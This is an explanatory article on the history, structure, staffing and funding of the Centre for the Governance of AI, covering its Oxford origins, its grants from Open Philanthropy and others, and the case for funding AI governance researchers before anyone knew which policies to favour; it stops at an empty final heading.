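# The Centre for the Governance of AI and Where Its Researchers Went: Early AI Governance Funding as a Bet on People

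## What is the Centre for the Governance of AI, and how did it grow out of Oxford?

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a non-profit research organisation with its main office in London. Its researchers study how governments and companies should handle artificial intelligence (AI), advise some of them, and train newcomers to do the same work. It began as a small group of academics at Yale and Oxford, spent its early years inside Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and left the university in 2021. People who trained or worked there have since taken jobs in government AI institutes, AI companies and think tanks. GovAI's early donors gave before anybody knew which AI policies were worth having, so the value of their donations depends a good deal on those people.

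AI governance is the study and practice of shaping how people build and use AI through laws, institutions, standards and company policies. For example, if a bank lets software decide who gets a loan, AI governance could include both a law requiring the bank to tell refused customers why and the bank's own policy that a clerk review every refusal.

Field-building is spending meant to increase the number, skill and connections of the people working on a problem, rather than to win a particular policy. A heart charity is building a field when it pays for young doctors to train in cardiology, but not when it campaigns for less salt in bread. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the FHI researcher Anders Sandberg (2024) describes academic field-building as persuading other practitioners that a topic deserves study, showing that progress on it is possible, writing research agendas, setting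 up organisations and, if all goes well, steering money towards the field. Open Philanthropy, GovAI's largest funder, recommended one of GovAI's grants as field-building. According to Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI*, the grant was meant to fund governance research and a "talent pipeline" into the field.

### Two founding dates

GovAI began as the Global Politics of AI Research Group, founded in 2016 at Yale, where Allan Dafoe worked before he settled at Oxford. A Governance of AI Program followed at Oxford in 2017. In 2018 Dafoe, then an associate professor in the international politics of AI at Oxford, set up the centre within FHI, and it succeeded both groups. GovAI's website gives 2018 as its founding date, but in the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) its director, Ben Garfinkel, counts its ten years from the start of the Yale group. Garfinkel was a founding member of that group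 and was involved at each later stage.

The dates are only two years apart, but the earlier one better shows how early the bet was. Garfinkel recalls that in 2016 the premise that AI would probably transform the world within decades was speculative. The most impressive systems at the time played Go and Atari games and had little practical use. There were no government AI institutes to advise and hardly any AI governance jobs to train people for.

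FHI was an unusual place that suited such a group. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, initially for three years, to study large questions about humanity's future. It was part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Sandberg writes that in its first years it had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and that they sometimes wrote papers on less relevant subjects to pay the bills. Around 2010 the institute turned from the ethics of human enhancement towards AI. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects, but the chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*, a 2014 bestseller. FHI researchers had also begun studying the politics of AI before Dafoe's group existed. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Carl Shulman and Bostrom published a model of a race between rival AI developers.

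Sandberg compares FHI to a greenhouse. Its members looked for a neglected topic, showed that progress was possible, attracted bright people to it, and let the topic go once it could continue without FHI. GovAI's history fits that description fairly well, except that nobody seems to have planned when FHI would let it go.

### An agenda made of questions

Dafoe published *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* in 2018, the year the centre opened. It listed many open problems for the field, without drafting any laws, and grouped them under technology, politics and ideals. The questions about technology were what AI progress depends on, how fast it might go, and how well anyone could forecast it. Dafoe used "politics" to mean how firms, governments, researchers and the public would compete or cooperate over AI, including the danger of a race between states. The questions about ideals were what institutions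 a well-governed world with advanced AI would have and which values they should serve.

The Future of Humanity Institute counts the agenda among its key papers on AI governance, and GovAI credits it with helping to define the field. Both organisations are judging their own work. The agenda is more useful as evidence that the group saw its task as working out which questions to ask.

That habit lasted for some time. In 2021 a team member said on a public forum that most of the group's work to date had been "fairly foundational" and that it had seldom taken a position on whether there should be more or less regulation. The group had started giving more concrete advice only in the previous year or two.

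By January 2019, before it had much of a policy programme, GovAI already described itself as an active adviser to governments and industry leaders. Its people had spoken at events involving the European Commission, the UK House of Lords and the US Congress. It was also writing about nearer-term matters, such as the malicious use of AI and China's AI strategy.

### Why it left the university

GovAI split from Oxford after DeepMind, the AI company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, offered Dafoe a senior role in 2021. According to GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, the university said he could not also keep his Oxford post, which he had to hold for GovAI to remain an Oxford research centre. The team chose to set up an independent non-profit.

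They gave two further reasons, which they had been weighing before the offer came. A non-profit would have much less administration and could take on new kinds of activity. The group had also spread well beyond Oxford, with most of its members at other universities, companies and think tanks. The list published at the relaunch shows this, with a core team of nine, including Garfinkel, and eighteen affiliates, most of whom had jobs elsewhere. GovAI was a network as much as an employer from early on, so it is hard to say who counts as having come out of it.

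The change took several months. *Centre for the Governance of AI*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, dates GovAI's independence to June 2021, while GovAI's own relaunch notice is dated 29 October. The EA Forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out which uses of money and careers help others most, and then act on the answer. Much of GovAI's early support came from effective altruist circles.

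At first, the team expected Dafoe to stay on as co-leader of the new organisation while working at DeepMind. A forum reader immediately objected that this was a conflict of interest for a group studying the regulation of AI companies. By the relaunch, GovAI had made Garfinkel Acting Director and Dafoe President, an advisory role. Garfinkel has led the organisation ever since, later as Director and now as Executive Director.

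### FHI's closure

FHI closed on 16 April 2024. The journalist Tom Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that a landing page with a four-paragraph statement replaced its website that day. According to the statement, the Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020, and in late 2023 decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

This is FHI's version of events. Oxford called the decision difficult and praised the institute's contribution. The forum post *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* quotes Oxford's response and dismisses it as a "non-statement".

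The Faculty's freeze on hiring and fundraising might explain why GovAI left Oxford, but the institute's closure cannot, because it came almost three years after the departure. The freeze was already in force when the DeepMind offer arrived, and it applied to GovAI, which was then part of the institute. The team did not mention the freeze when they announced the move. However, when Garfinkel reviewed the year in January 2022, the first benefits of leaving that he named were more flexibility in hiring and fundraising. This is only suggestive, since any group leaving a large university would probably say something similar. Most likely, Dafoe's job determined the timing, and Oxford's rules had by then made staying unattractive.

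At first GovAI's separation from FHI was more legal than physical. It kept offices in the same Oxford building, and Garfinkel was still a research fellow at FHI and head of its AI governance team. Several of the people who set up GovAI also came from FHI, including the philosopher Toby Ord, who still sits on GovAI's board. In the spring of 2024, as FHI's last contracts ran out, GovAI had 25 people and was planning to grow. If it had remained a centre within the Faculty, the freeze would presumably have ruled that out.

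Leaving Oxford also changed the group's plans. In the relaunch notice, the team said that their research would stay largely the same, but that the freedom of a non-profit would let them do more field-building. They already ran a fellowship for junior researchers twice a year, and now they planned a conference and student prizes and talked of trying out grants and scholarships. The training programmes for which GovAI is now best known began at Oxford and grew large after the group left.

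### From sponsored project to separate charity

The Centre became only partly independent in 2021. A new charity needs a legal body, a bank account, a payroll and someone to answer to the regulator, all of which take time to set up. Fiscal sponsorship lets a project rely on an existing charity for these. That charity receives the donations, handles employment and accounts, and takes legal responsibility, while the project runs its own work.

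GovAI's sponsor appears under two names. In 2021 the team thanked the Centre for Effective Altruism for "temporary fiscal sponsorship", but in later reports they name Effective Ventures. The two names very probably describe one arrangement, because the Centre for Effective Altruism was a project of Effective Ventures (Nathan, 2024, *CEA is spinning out of Effective Ventures*).

The temporary arrangement lasted about three years. In GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024), Garfinkel's team announced that they would leave Effective Ventures, and they completed the move before the end of 2024. According to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), GovAI now legally consists of an American charity and a British non-profit company that the charity wholly controls.

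At the same time, the advisory board became a board of directors, with legal responsibility for the organisation rather than only the power to recommend. Dafoe, GovAI's founder, and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra stepped down. Dafoe no longer had a formal role in running GovAI, though its website still listed him as an affiliate in 2025. Ord stayed, as did Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. After considering dozens of candidates, the board added two academics, Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University, who had already been a GovAI affiliate in 2021, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. The British subsidiary has its own board of three members, two of whom are GovAI employees.

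### Growth, London and Washington

GovAI's size is known only from its own reports, which give these figures:

| Date | People | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 9 | Core team at the relaunch, including Garfinkel |
| Start of 2024 | About 20 | Full-time staff, permanent and visiting |
| May 2024 | 25 | Research and operations team |
| End of 2024 | 30 | Full-time staff, permanent and visiting |
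| End of 2025 | 40 | Full-time staff, permanent and visiting |

Another six people were due to start in January 2026. The rows are not quite comparable. Research Scholars, who come for a year, hold most of the visiting positions, and in 2024 the core research team also included some academics whom GovAI did not formally employ. The count does not seem to include the much larger number of people on GovAI's three-month fellowships.

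A good part of GovAI's growth was in administration. The operations team more than doubled in 2024, partly because GovAI had to take over work that Effective Ventures had done for it. The research team grew from 11 to 17 during 2025, when GovAI also hired recruiters, office staff and a general counsel. GovAI's managers justify the larger back office by saying it can support up to 30 more staff and over 100 fellows a year, but it is not yet clear whether it will.

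In April 2025 GovAI moved its British office from Oxford to King's Cross in central London. The team had said beforehand that London offered more people to hire, other civil society groups to work with, and policymakers nearby. Being closer to policymakers fits a slow change in how GovAI describes its purpose. In 2021 the team spoke of building a global research community. By early 2026 its stated mission was to help decision-makers "navigate the transition to a world with advanced AI", with research and training as the two means of doing so.

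The centre expanded into Washington later and more gradually. In 2024 the team hoped to hire one or two policy researchers there, and at the end of that year they acknowledged spending comparatively little time on American policymakers. The first Washington fellowship began in October 2025. The centre planned to open a permanent office in 2026 for the fellows and a growing number of researchers based in the city.

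The centre's leadership has changed much less than its location. Garfinkel, who joined the Yale group in 2016, still leads the centre, and Markus Anderljung, who helped arrange its exit from Oxford, is Director of Policy and Research. The newer members of the senior team work in operations and training. Abraham Rowe became Director of Operations and Valerie Belu became Director of Talent in June 2025.

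## Who funded its early years, and how much did they spend?

Open Philanthropy was GovAI's main early funder. Before 2021 it made three grants specifically for Allan Dafoe's group, totaling about $1.2 million. It also gave far larger sums to FHI, part of which funded the same group. It made much bigger grants after GovAI left Oxford, and by June 2025 it had committed at least $16.5 million to GovAI and its predecessors.

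Open Philanthropy mostly recommends grants for other donors to pay. The main donor is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Both organisations publish descriptions of the grants, so one grant can look like two.

### One professor and two assistants

Two of GovAI's later funders funded AI policy work at FHI before Dafoe's group existed. According to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), FHI and a Cambridge centre shared a £1 million grant for policy and technical research. The grant came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston non-profit, with money from Open Philanthropy and Elon Musk.

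Open Philanthropy first paid for Dafoe's own project in July 2017, with two gifts to Yale totalling $299,320. Good Ventures' *Yale University — Research on the Global Politics of AI* lists what the budget covered: two full-time research assistants, travel and conferences, and Dafoe's salary, relocation and health insurance for his work at FHI over the next year. The money therefore helped pay for the move that brought the group to Oxford.

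Open Philanthropy later gave the University of Oxford £323,646, then worth $429,770, for the same research under Dafoe. This gift probably dates from 2018 or 2019, because Open Philanthropy mentioned the 2017 money when describing it and still called itself the Open Philanthropy Project, a name it had dropped by the time it described its 2020 grant.

Musk's money reached Dafoe directly in July 2018. Conn (2018), in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, lists ten grants that FLI made from Musk's donation, most of them for technical work. Dafoe's $276,000 was the joint largest. It was for research on four subjects, set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Governance of AI Programme* (2023):

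- Chinese AI research and policy thinking
- relations between governments and AI firms
- ways of verifying agreements about AI
- properties of AI systems that might affect how states govern them

In May 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended the next grant, $450,000 for GovAI to host two senior researchers and a postdoctoral researcher as visitors. The money went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that helps university groups with spending and hiring that their universities make difficult. The freeze on FHI's hiring and fundraising began the same year, so it may have been easier to pay people through an outside charity.

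### Smaller funders

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money from a few wealthy donors, chiefly the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The amounts of its individual grants are less certain than Open Philanthropy's. Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (November 2024)*, a page in an unofficial database of grants, lists six awards that appear to be SFF's and total about $1.7 million. The database marks the 2025 award as verified but flags at least two of the others as needing attention. Its figures for 2021 alone total $861,000, which is compatible with the EA Forum's statement that SFF had given over $600,000 by July 2022.

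The largest SFF award was $756,000 for 2025. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)* records only $60,000 of this as an ordinary grant and the other $696,000 as matching funding, which normally depends on what other people give.

Effective Altruism Funds, which pools donations and has grantmakers distribute them, had given GovAI over $170,000 by July 2022, according to the EA Forum.

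### The grants in order

These are the grants to GovAI and its predecessors whose exact or nearly exact amounts are public. The SFF figures come from Longterm Wiki and are rounded.

| Date | Funder | Amount | Recipient and route | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $299,320 | Yale University | Dafoe's research on the global politics of AI |
| Probably 2018 or 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $429,770 | University of Oxford | The same research, at FHI |
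| July 2018 | Future of Life Institute | $276,000 | Dafoe, at Yale | Research on four subjects |
| May 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $450,000 | GovAI, through BERI | General support, for three visiting researchers |
| First half of 2021 | SFF | $270,000 in two awards | GovAI at FHI, at least partly through BERI | General support |
| Second half of 2021 | SFF | $591,000 | GovAI | General support |
| December 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $2,537,600 | GovAI, through the Centre for Effective Altruism | Field-building: research and a talent pipeline |
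| September 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $50,532 | GovAI | Workshop on computing power |
| Late 2022 or early 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $19,200 | GovAI | Research assistant |
| First half of 2023 | SFF | $116,000 | GovAI, through Effective Ventures | General support |
| May 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $3,000,000 | GovAI | General support: research and a talent pipeline |
| Second half of 2023 | SFF | $5,000 | GovAI | General support |
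| October 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $2,500,000 | GovAI | General support: research and building the research community |
| November 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $400,000 over two years | GovAI | As in October 2024 |
| November 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $600,000 over three years | GovAI | As in October 2024 |
| February 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $2,995,207 in two grants | GovAI | As in October 2024 |
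| February 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $441,613 | GovAI | Field-building: research and a talent pipeline |
| June 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $2,800,000 | GovAI | General support: research and a talent pipeline |
| 2025 | SFF | $756,000, mostly matching funds | GovAI | None given |

Open Philanthropy's rows add up as follows:

| Period | Sum | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2021 | $1,179,090 | 7% |
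| December 2021 to May 2023 | $5,607,332 | 34% |
| October 2024 to June 2025 | $9,736,820 | 59% |
| Total | $16,523,242 | 100% |

The May 2023 grant is easy to count twice because two entries list it at different amounts. Open Philanthropy at one point listed it as $1.5 million, after an update in March 2024. Good Ventures lists it as $3 million, after another update that July. The grant was increased, so half of the money in the May 2023 row was decided in 2024.

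The February 2025 entries, $2,995,207 and $441,613, are very probably separate. Open Philanthropy lists them under different titles, and Good Ventures' *GovAI — AI Governance Field-building (February 2025)* presents the smaller one as a successor to the December 2021 field-building grant. Overlap is possible because the larger entry already combines two grants and both entries have the same date. If they did overlap, the total would fall by less than 3%.

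A bigger problem with the $16.5 million total is that it leaves out a grant. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* reports that the $2.8 million follows support given in May 2025, which is not in any of the rows above. The true total is therefore higher by an unknown amount.

### What FHI's grants add

The early figure of $1.2 million is also too low, probably by a larger proportion. Open Philanthropy lists eight grants to FHI, worth $20.4 million in total. Much of that was for other things, such as biosecurity, doctoral students and a general programme for research scholars, but at least two of the grants helped fund GovAI.

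Open Philanthropy gave the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) a general support grant of $1,995,425 in March 2017. FHI planned to put £1 million into reserves and spend the rest on junior staff, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017). At the time, the whole institute spent about £1 million a year, mostly from academic grants that arrived irregularly. Larger reserves would let it offer people jobs without waiting to hear about the next grant.

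The other grant was much larger. In July 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended up to £13.4 million for FHI over three years, part of it conditional on successful hiring, and it had committed $12,250,810 of this by its last update in January 2021. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* lists the largest parts as a training programme under the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt and money to attract and keep staff in biosecurity and in the Governance of AI Program. It also confirms that the 2017 grant paid for part of the Governance of AI Program. Neither grant description includes a breakdown of the money.

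Because the split is unknown, the table below can only show how much it would matter. It assumes that a given share of the 2018 award went to GovAI and was all spent during the Oxford years, and it ignores the 2017 grant. The shares are illustrative, not estimates of FHI's actual split.

| Share of the 2018 award spent on GovAI | Early money from Open Philanthropy | Early money as a share of its total |
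|---|---|---|
| None | $1.2 million | 7% |
| One tenth | $2.4 million | 14% |
| One quarter | $4.2 million | 22% |
| One third | $5.3 million | 26% |

A third seems high for GovAI's share of the award, which also covered biosecurity, the training programme and other research on AI and humanity's long-term future. A tenth would be enough to double the early bet. A reasonable guess is that Open Philanthropy spent two to four million dollars on the group before it left Oxford, but there is very little evidence for this. On any of these assumptions, most of Open Philanthropy's money came after GovAI had left Oxford and had some track record.

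### From research to a "talent pipeline"

The grants changed in purpose as well as size. In 2017 Open Philanthropy funded one professor's research and the assistants who helped him with it. FLI's 2018 grant was also a conventional academic award, for which Dafoe promised publications, workshops and consultations with people working in AI development and policy.

Open Philanthropy's 2018 award to FHI was partly about talent, but talent there meant staff for the institute. The 2020 visitors were also established or nearly established researchers. The field-building grant of December 2021 was the first to GovAI whose purposes included a talent pipeline, a way for newcomers to enter the field whether or not they stayed at GovAI. Two months earlier, the team had announced that independence would let them do more field-building, so Open Philanthropy's new wording may reflect GovAI's plans as much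 as a change of mind by the funder.

Open Philanthropy's wording has varied since then. In May 2023 it again mentioned the pipeline. In its general support grants from October 2024 to February 2025, it wrote that GovAI "helps build the AI governance research community". It mentioned the pipeline again in the field-building grant of February 2025 and in the general support of June 2025. Grantmakers reuse text, so these small differences probably mean little.

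Grants whose descriptions mention a talent pipeline come to about $8.8 million, or 53% of Open Philanthropy's total. GovAI did not necessarily spend all of that on training, because every description also mentions research and most of the money was general support, which a recipient may spend as it thinks best.

### What GovAI spent

GovAI's spending tripled in two years. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) and the two reports after it give these totals:

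| Year | Spending | Change on the year before | Staff costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $3.9 million | Not given | $2.5 million, including contractors |
| 2024 | $6.07 million | Up 56% | About $3.6 million |
| 2025 | $11.9 million | Up 96% | About $7.1 million |

Open Philanthropy's three grants to Dafoe's group before 2021 would together cover about five weeks of GovAI's spending at its 2025 rate.

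GovAI spent roughly 60% of its budget on staff in both 2024 and 2025, even as it grew. The proportion spent on offices and equipment rose from about 10% to about 20%, or from $0.6 million to $2.4 million. Part of that was the one-off cost of fitting out the new London office, so spending in 2025 was somewhat higher than it would be in a normal year. In 2024, GovAI left its fiscal sponsor and spent 13% of its budget on contract services, including lawyers, so legal work was probably the unusual expense that year.

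These figures do not show the cost of GovAI's three-month fellowships, which matters most for judging a bet on training. GovAI's staff costs combine fellows with researchers, operations staff and managers, so outsiders cannot work out the cost per fellow who went on to a job in the field.

From May 2023 to June 2025, Open Philanthropy awarded GovAI $12.7 million, equal to 58% of the $21.9 million that GovAI spent from 2023 to 2025. This is a rough estimate of Open Philanthropy's share of the funding. The missing grant of May 2025 would raise it, as would any money left over from December 2021. But some of the $12.7 million was for later years, since the two grants of November 2024 run for two and three years, and excluding that money would lower the share. The estimate is consistent with what GovAI expected in the spring of 2024, when it was about to secure a commitment from Open Philanthropy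 that would cover most of its expenses for two years.

Other donors paid for much of the rest, but GovAI has seldom said how much each gave. In 2023 its large donors included the Waking Up Foundation, the Fickel Family Foundation and an anonymous donor, and small donors together gave over $100,000. In 2024 GovAI also thanked Frank Batten IV and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors. Longview gave again in 2025. The awards of known size for that year, from Open Philanthropy and SFF, total about $7 million. GovAI spent at least $4.9 million more than that, which must have come from earlier grants, the missing May grant and donors whose amounts are not public.

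## Why pay for researchers before knowing which policies to support?

Open Philanthropy published hardly any argument for its early grants to Dafoe's group. When it announced the Oxford gift, it named the subject and the professor but gave no reason for choosing either. For the 2020 grant, it wrote that it saw the pros and cons much as it had in past writeups, and that a committee had set the amount by combining its members' judgments. Two of its staff explained the reasoning in essays about AI and field-building in general. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder, wrote his in 2016, and Luke Muehlhauser, who led the AI governance grantmaking, wrote his in 2017 and 2020.

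### Not knowing which policies would help

Both men cared most about transformative AI. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines this roughly as future AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Neither man knew which present-day policies would make such a change go well.

Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, for instance, might make a catastrophe less likely. But Muehlhauser pointed out in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* that it might also favour AI development in countries with lower safety standards. He was just as unsure about speeding up AI in general. The faster economic growth it brought could make politics more cooperative, but people would have less time to prepare.

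Strategic uncertainty means not knowing which goals or policies in a field would do the most good. Sign uncertainty means not knowing whether an action does more good than harm. A clinic faces strategic uncertainty when it cannot tell which of two harmless drugs works better, and sign uncertainty when a drug might make its patients sicker.

In the notes that Open Philanthropy published with the 2020 essay, Muehlhauser works out how much the possibility of harm reduces the value of a $1 million grant:

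| | Grant that cannot do harm | Grant that might do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no effect | 60% | 40% |
| Chance of 100 units of harm | 0% | 20% |
| Chance of 100 units of benefit | 40% | 40% |
| Expected benefit | 40 units | 20 units |
| Cost of each expected unit | $25,000 | $50,000 |

Expected benefit is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The riskier grant is twice as likely to help as to harm, but each unit of expected benefit costs twice as much. This matters to a funder that practises "hits-based giving", accepting many failures in exchange for a few very large successes. A grant that achieves nothing wastes only its own money, but a harmful one also cancels out some of the good that other grants do. Muehlhauser had encountered uncertainty about whether a grant would help or harm more often in AI governance than in some of Open Philanthropy's other work,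 such as grants for technical research on AI safety.

He therefore prioritized few specific policies. He listed GovAI among his grantees twice, once for research that could reveal which goals were worth pursuing and once for broad field-building, which included finding capable people and helping them enter the field. He did not rule out advocacy, and Open Philanthropy also funded work towards a few goals it had come to believe in, such as better ways of checking that advanced AI systems are reliable. But he had no concrete list of such goals, because his expectations about them were still changing.

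Karnofsky had reached a similar conclusion in 2016 in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He preferred work that was likely to be useful however AI developed, and one of his main goals was to get more people thinking about the risks. He thought a growing field might be useful even if its members' first research was not. He mainly had people with technical backgrounds in mind, so his essay supports training machine-learning researchers more strongly than training policy advisers. But he also wanted more institutions to work out how governments and companies should react to different scenarios, which is close to what Dafoe set out to do in his 2018 agenda.

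### Lessons from older fields

In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), Muehlhauser looked at how earlier philanthropists had tried to build up young fields. He found that they had used most of the obvious methods, such as funding fellowships, conferences, professorships and research centres, and that these often worked.

Bioethics is the case most like the bet on GovAI, and the one Muehlhauser studied most thoroughly. In the 1960s, heart transplants and research scandals raised ethical questions that most American doctors did not want to spend time on. Philosophers and theologians worked on them full time, with money from foundations and the government. When official commissions and courts needed experts in the 1970s and 1980s, the bioethicists had already studied these questions, and they had a large influence on early laws and rulings. Muehlhauser thinks $10–20 million from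 early funders probably played a major part in that influence. His impression is that the field would have grown much more slowly without philanthropists, though he admits this is hard to know.

Neoliberalism, the movement for free trade, deregulation and limited government, took longer to succeed. Twenty-six thinkers met in 1938 to discuss how to revive economic liberalism. The economist Friedrich Hayek later persuaded many allies and donors to cultivate academics and other intellectuals for the long term instead of seeking quick political wins. When inflation and stagnation discredited the prevailing economics in the 1970s, the movement had an alternative ready and supporters in universities and government. But Muehlhauser suspects that support from big business mattered more than Hayek's strategy. Companies and wealthy people stood to gain from neoliberal policies and could afford to promote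 them, so the same long-term strategy might achieve less for ideas without rich beneficiaries.

These histories do not show how often such bets succeed. Muehlhauser chose his cases partly because they resembled the young field of AI risk and partly because good sources existed, and historians write more about fields that grew. He included two fields that stayed small, but he did not try to compare the number of successes with the number of failures. He also warned that, apart from bioethics, he had studied the cases quickly. At best, the cases show that a small group of prepared people can matter a great deal once somebody wants their advice.

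### The argument in steps

Together, the essays support an argument that neither Karnofsky nor Muehlhauser put in quite this form:

1. Nobody yet knows which AI policies are good, and some plausible ones may do harm.
2. Expertise takes years to build.
3. Governments and companies may want it suddenly.
4. People can change their minds as they learn, while a law or campaign commits its backers.
5. A funder should therefore pay for people now and leave the choice of policy until later.

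The conclusion rests on option value, the value of being able to choose later, with more knowledge. Travellers pay for it when they buy a refundable train ticket instead of a cheaper non-refundable one.

The breakup of the Soviet Union in 1991 is good evidence that demand for experts can come suddenly. There were more than 27,000 nuclear weapons on Soviet territory. Two American foundations, Carnegie and MacArthur, had funded a task force on nuclear proliferation, and one of its experts, Ash Carter, took its findings to senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Nunn later recalled that they built a consensus among senators in three to four weeks. Carter helped draft the resulting law, under which the United States paid to dismantle or secure Soviet weapons. Muehlhauser uses the story only to illustrate how much technology governance can achieve, but it is also a good example of experts being ready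 when politicians needed them.

Something similar happened in AI policy. In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities asked 229 people how they would feel about funders supporting each of 53 possible goals, and 107 responded. Open Philanthropy had commissioned the study, published as *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November. One of the researchers later wrote that events since then had opened "various policy windows", and that readers might find odd omissions in the results.

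The survey is also evidence that learning which goals to pursue can be slow. Open Philanthropy had first funded Dafoe more than five years earlier, and it was still paying to find out. If experts learn little before a decision has to be made, there is little to gain by leaving it to them.

The contrast between flexible people and rigid laws is also weaker than it sounds. The programme Nunn and Lugar created changed several times and grew to cover other weapons and countries, while the early bioethicists' ideas shaped how medical students were taught for generations.

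### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a government will one day choose between two AI policies. The right one would be worth +10 and the wrong one −10, and today each policy is equally likely to be the right one. Backing either now has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0, so the funder has no reason to spend money on it.

Now suppose the funder trains an adviser, who learns more before the government has to choose and then picks correctly 70% of the time. If the adviser is in post when the government chooses, and the government listens, the training is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4. But most trainees will be somewhere else by then. If the chance of being in post is 20%, the training is worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8.

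In general, an adviser with accuracy *p* and a chance *q* of being in post is worth 10*q*(2*p* − 1). This gives the following values:

| Adviser's accuracy | 5% chance of being in post | 20% chance | 50% chance | Certain to be in post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.1 | −0.4 | −1 | −2 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 2 |
| 70% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 0.4 | 1.6 | 4 | 8 |

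An adviser's accuracy determines whether the result is good or bad, and the chance of being in post affects only its size. An adviser who is right half the time does no better than guessing, so the training was pointless. If advisers are right less often than that, placing more of them makes things worse. This could happen if, for example, their teachers had passed on a mistaken belief that made the wrong policy look right.

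Funders can count placements much more easily than they can measure judgment. Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, conceded in *Potential risks from advanced AI* that growing the field was "not a sure thing" as a strategy, but thought it at least gave funders something to track. In terms of the example, a funder who tracks growth learns something about *q* but very little about *p*.

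The value of 0.8 also leaves out the cost of training. If the same money could do 0.8 units of good elsewhere, the funder only breaks even.

The example also leaves out whoever would otherwise have had the job, and assumes that without the adviser the government would do nothing or toss a coin. If the job would have gone to someone else who is right 70% of the time, the funder has gained nothing. If that person would have been right 80% of the time, the funder does 2 units of harm by getting the adviser into the job, or an expected 0.4 units when the adviser has a 20% chance of getting it.

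The result also changes if the wrong policy does more harm than the right one does good. Suppose the wrong policy is worth −30 instead of −10. An adviser must then be right 75% of the time to break even, and having an adviser in post who is right 70% of the time is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2.

But such an adviser can still be useful by sometimes recommending neither policy. Suppose the evidence is clear half the time, and the adviser is then right in 90% of cases. The other half of the time the adviser guesses between the two policies, and so is right 70% of the time overall. If the adviser recommends a policy only when the evidence is clear, the training is worth 0.5 × (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30) = 3. So when mistakes do a lot of harm, a funder should want advisers who are willing to say they don't know. This counts in favor of GovAI's early reluctance to take sides on regulation, which an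 impatient donor might have seen as a weakness.

### Do trained people just repeat their teachers' assumptions?

A funder who pays for people still influences policy, because newcomers pick up ideas about what matters from whoever trains them. Robert Baker, a historian of medical ethics whom Muehlhauser quotes, provides good evidence for this. None of the 94 American medical schools that answered a 1972 survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of medical schools did. Doctors had not written textbooks for such courses, so instructors used one by two bioethicists, and students learned to think in its terms. The early bioethicists tended to be more cautious than doctors about new medical technology. People still argue about whether their influence was good, and the foundations that paid for it can hardly claim to have been neutral.

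Open Philanthropy was not neutral about AI either. In 2016 Karnofsky thought that government regulation of AI would "probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive" then. Muehlhauser wanted to find people passionate about making transformative AI go well, who would already believe that AI might transform the world. Karnofsky also worried that he and his colleagues were in an "echo chamber" in which their advisers and the effective altruism community reinforced their views.

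One reply is that people can share a concern without agreeing on what to do about it. Muehlhauser's study of American conservative lawyers, which draws mostly on a history by the political scientist Steven Teles, partly supports this. From the 1970s, the law professor Henry Manne ran seminars that taught economics to judges, and 40% of federal judges had attended one by 1990. They included Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Clarence Thomas, who later served on the Supreme Court as a liberal and a conservative, so Manne's teaching evidently did not dictate their conclusions.

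The Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers, is a less comfortable example. Its members spent decades debating how judges should read the Constitution. Conservatives gave up several theories before settling on one, but they remained conservatives throughout. GovAI's trainees may well be similarly open-minded about which AI policies to support, but much less so about whether advanced AI deserves special attention. Anyone who thinks governments should worry less about transformative AI and more about problems like biased hiring software has good reason to see the grants as taking a side.

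Shared assumptions also reduce the benefit of training more people. Suppose, in the invented example, that the government follows the majority view of three advisers, each right 70% of the time. If they judge independently, the majority is right about 78% of the time, and their advice is worth 5.7. If they all learned the same assumptions and always agree, none of them will notice when a shared assumption is wrong, and their combined advice is worth 4, the same as one adviser's.

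### Should the funders have waited?

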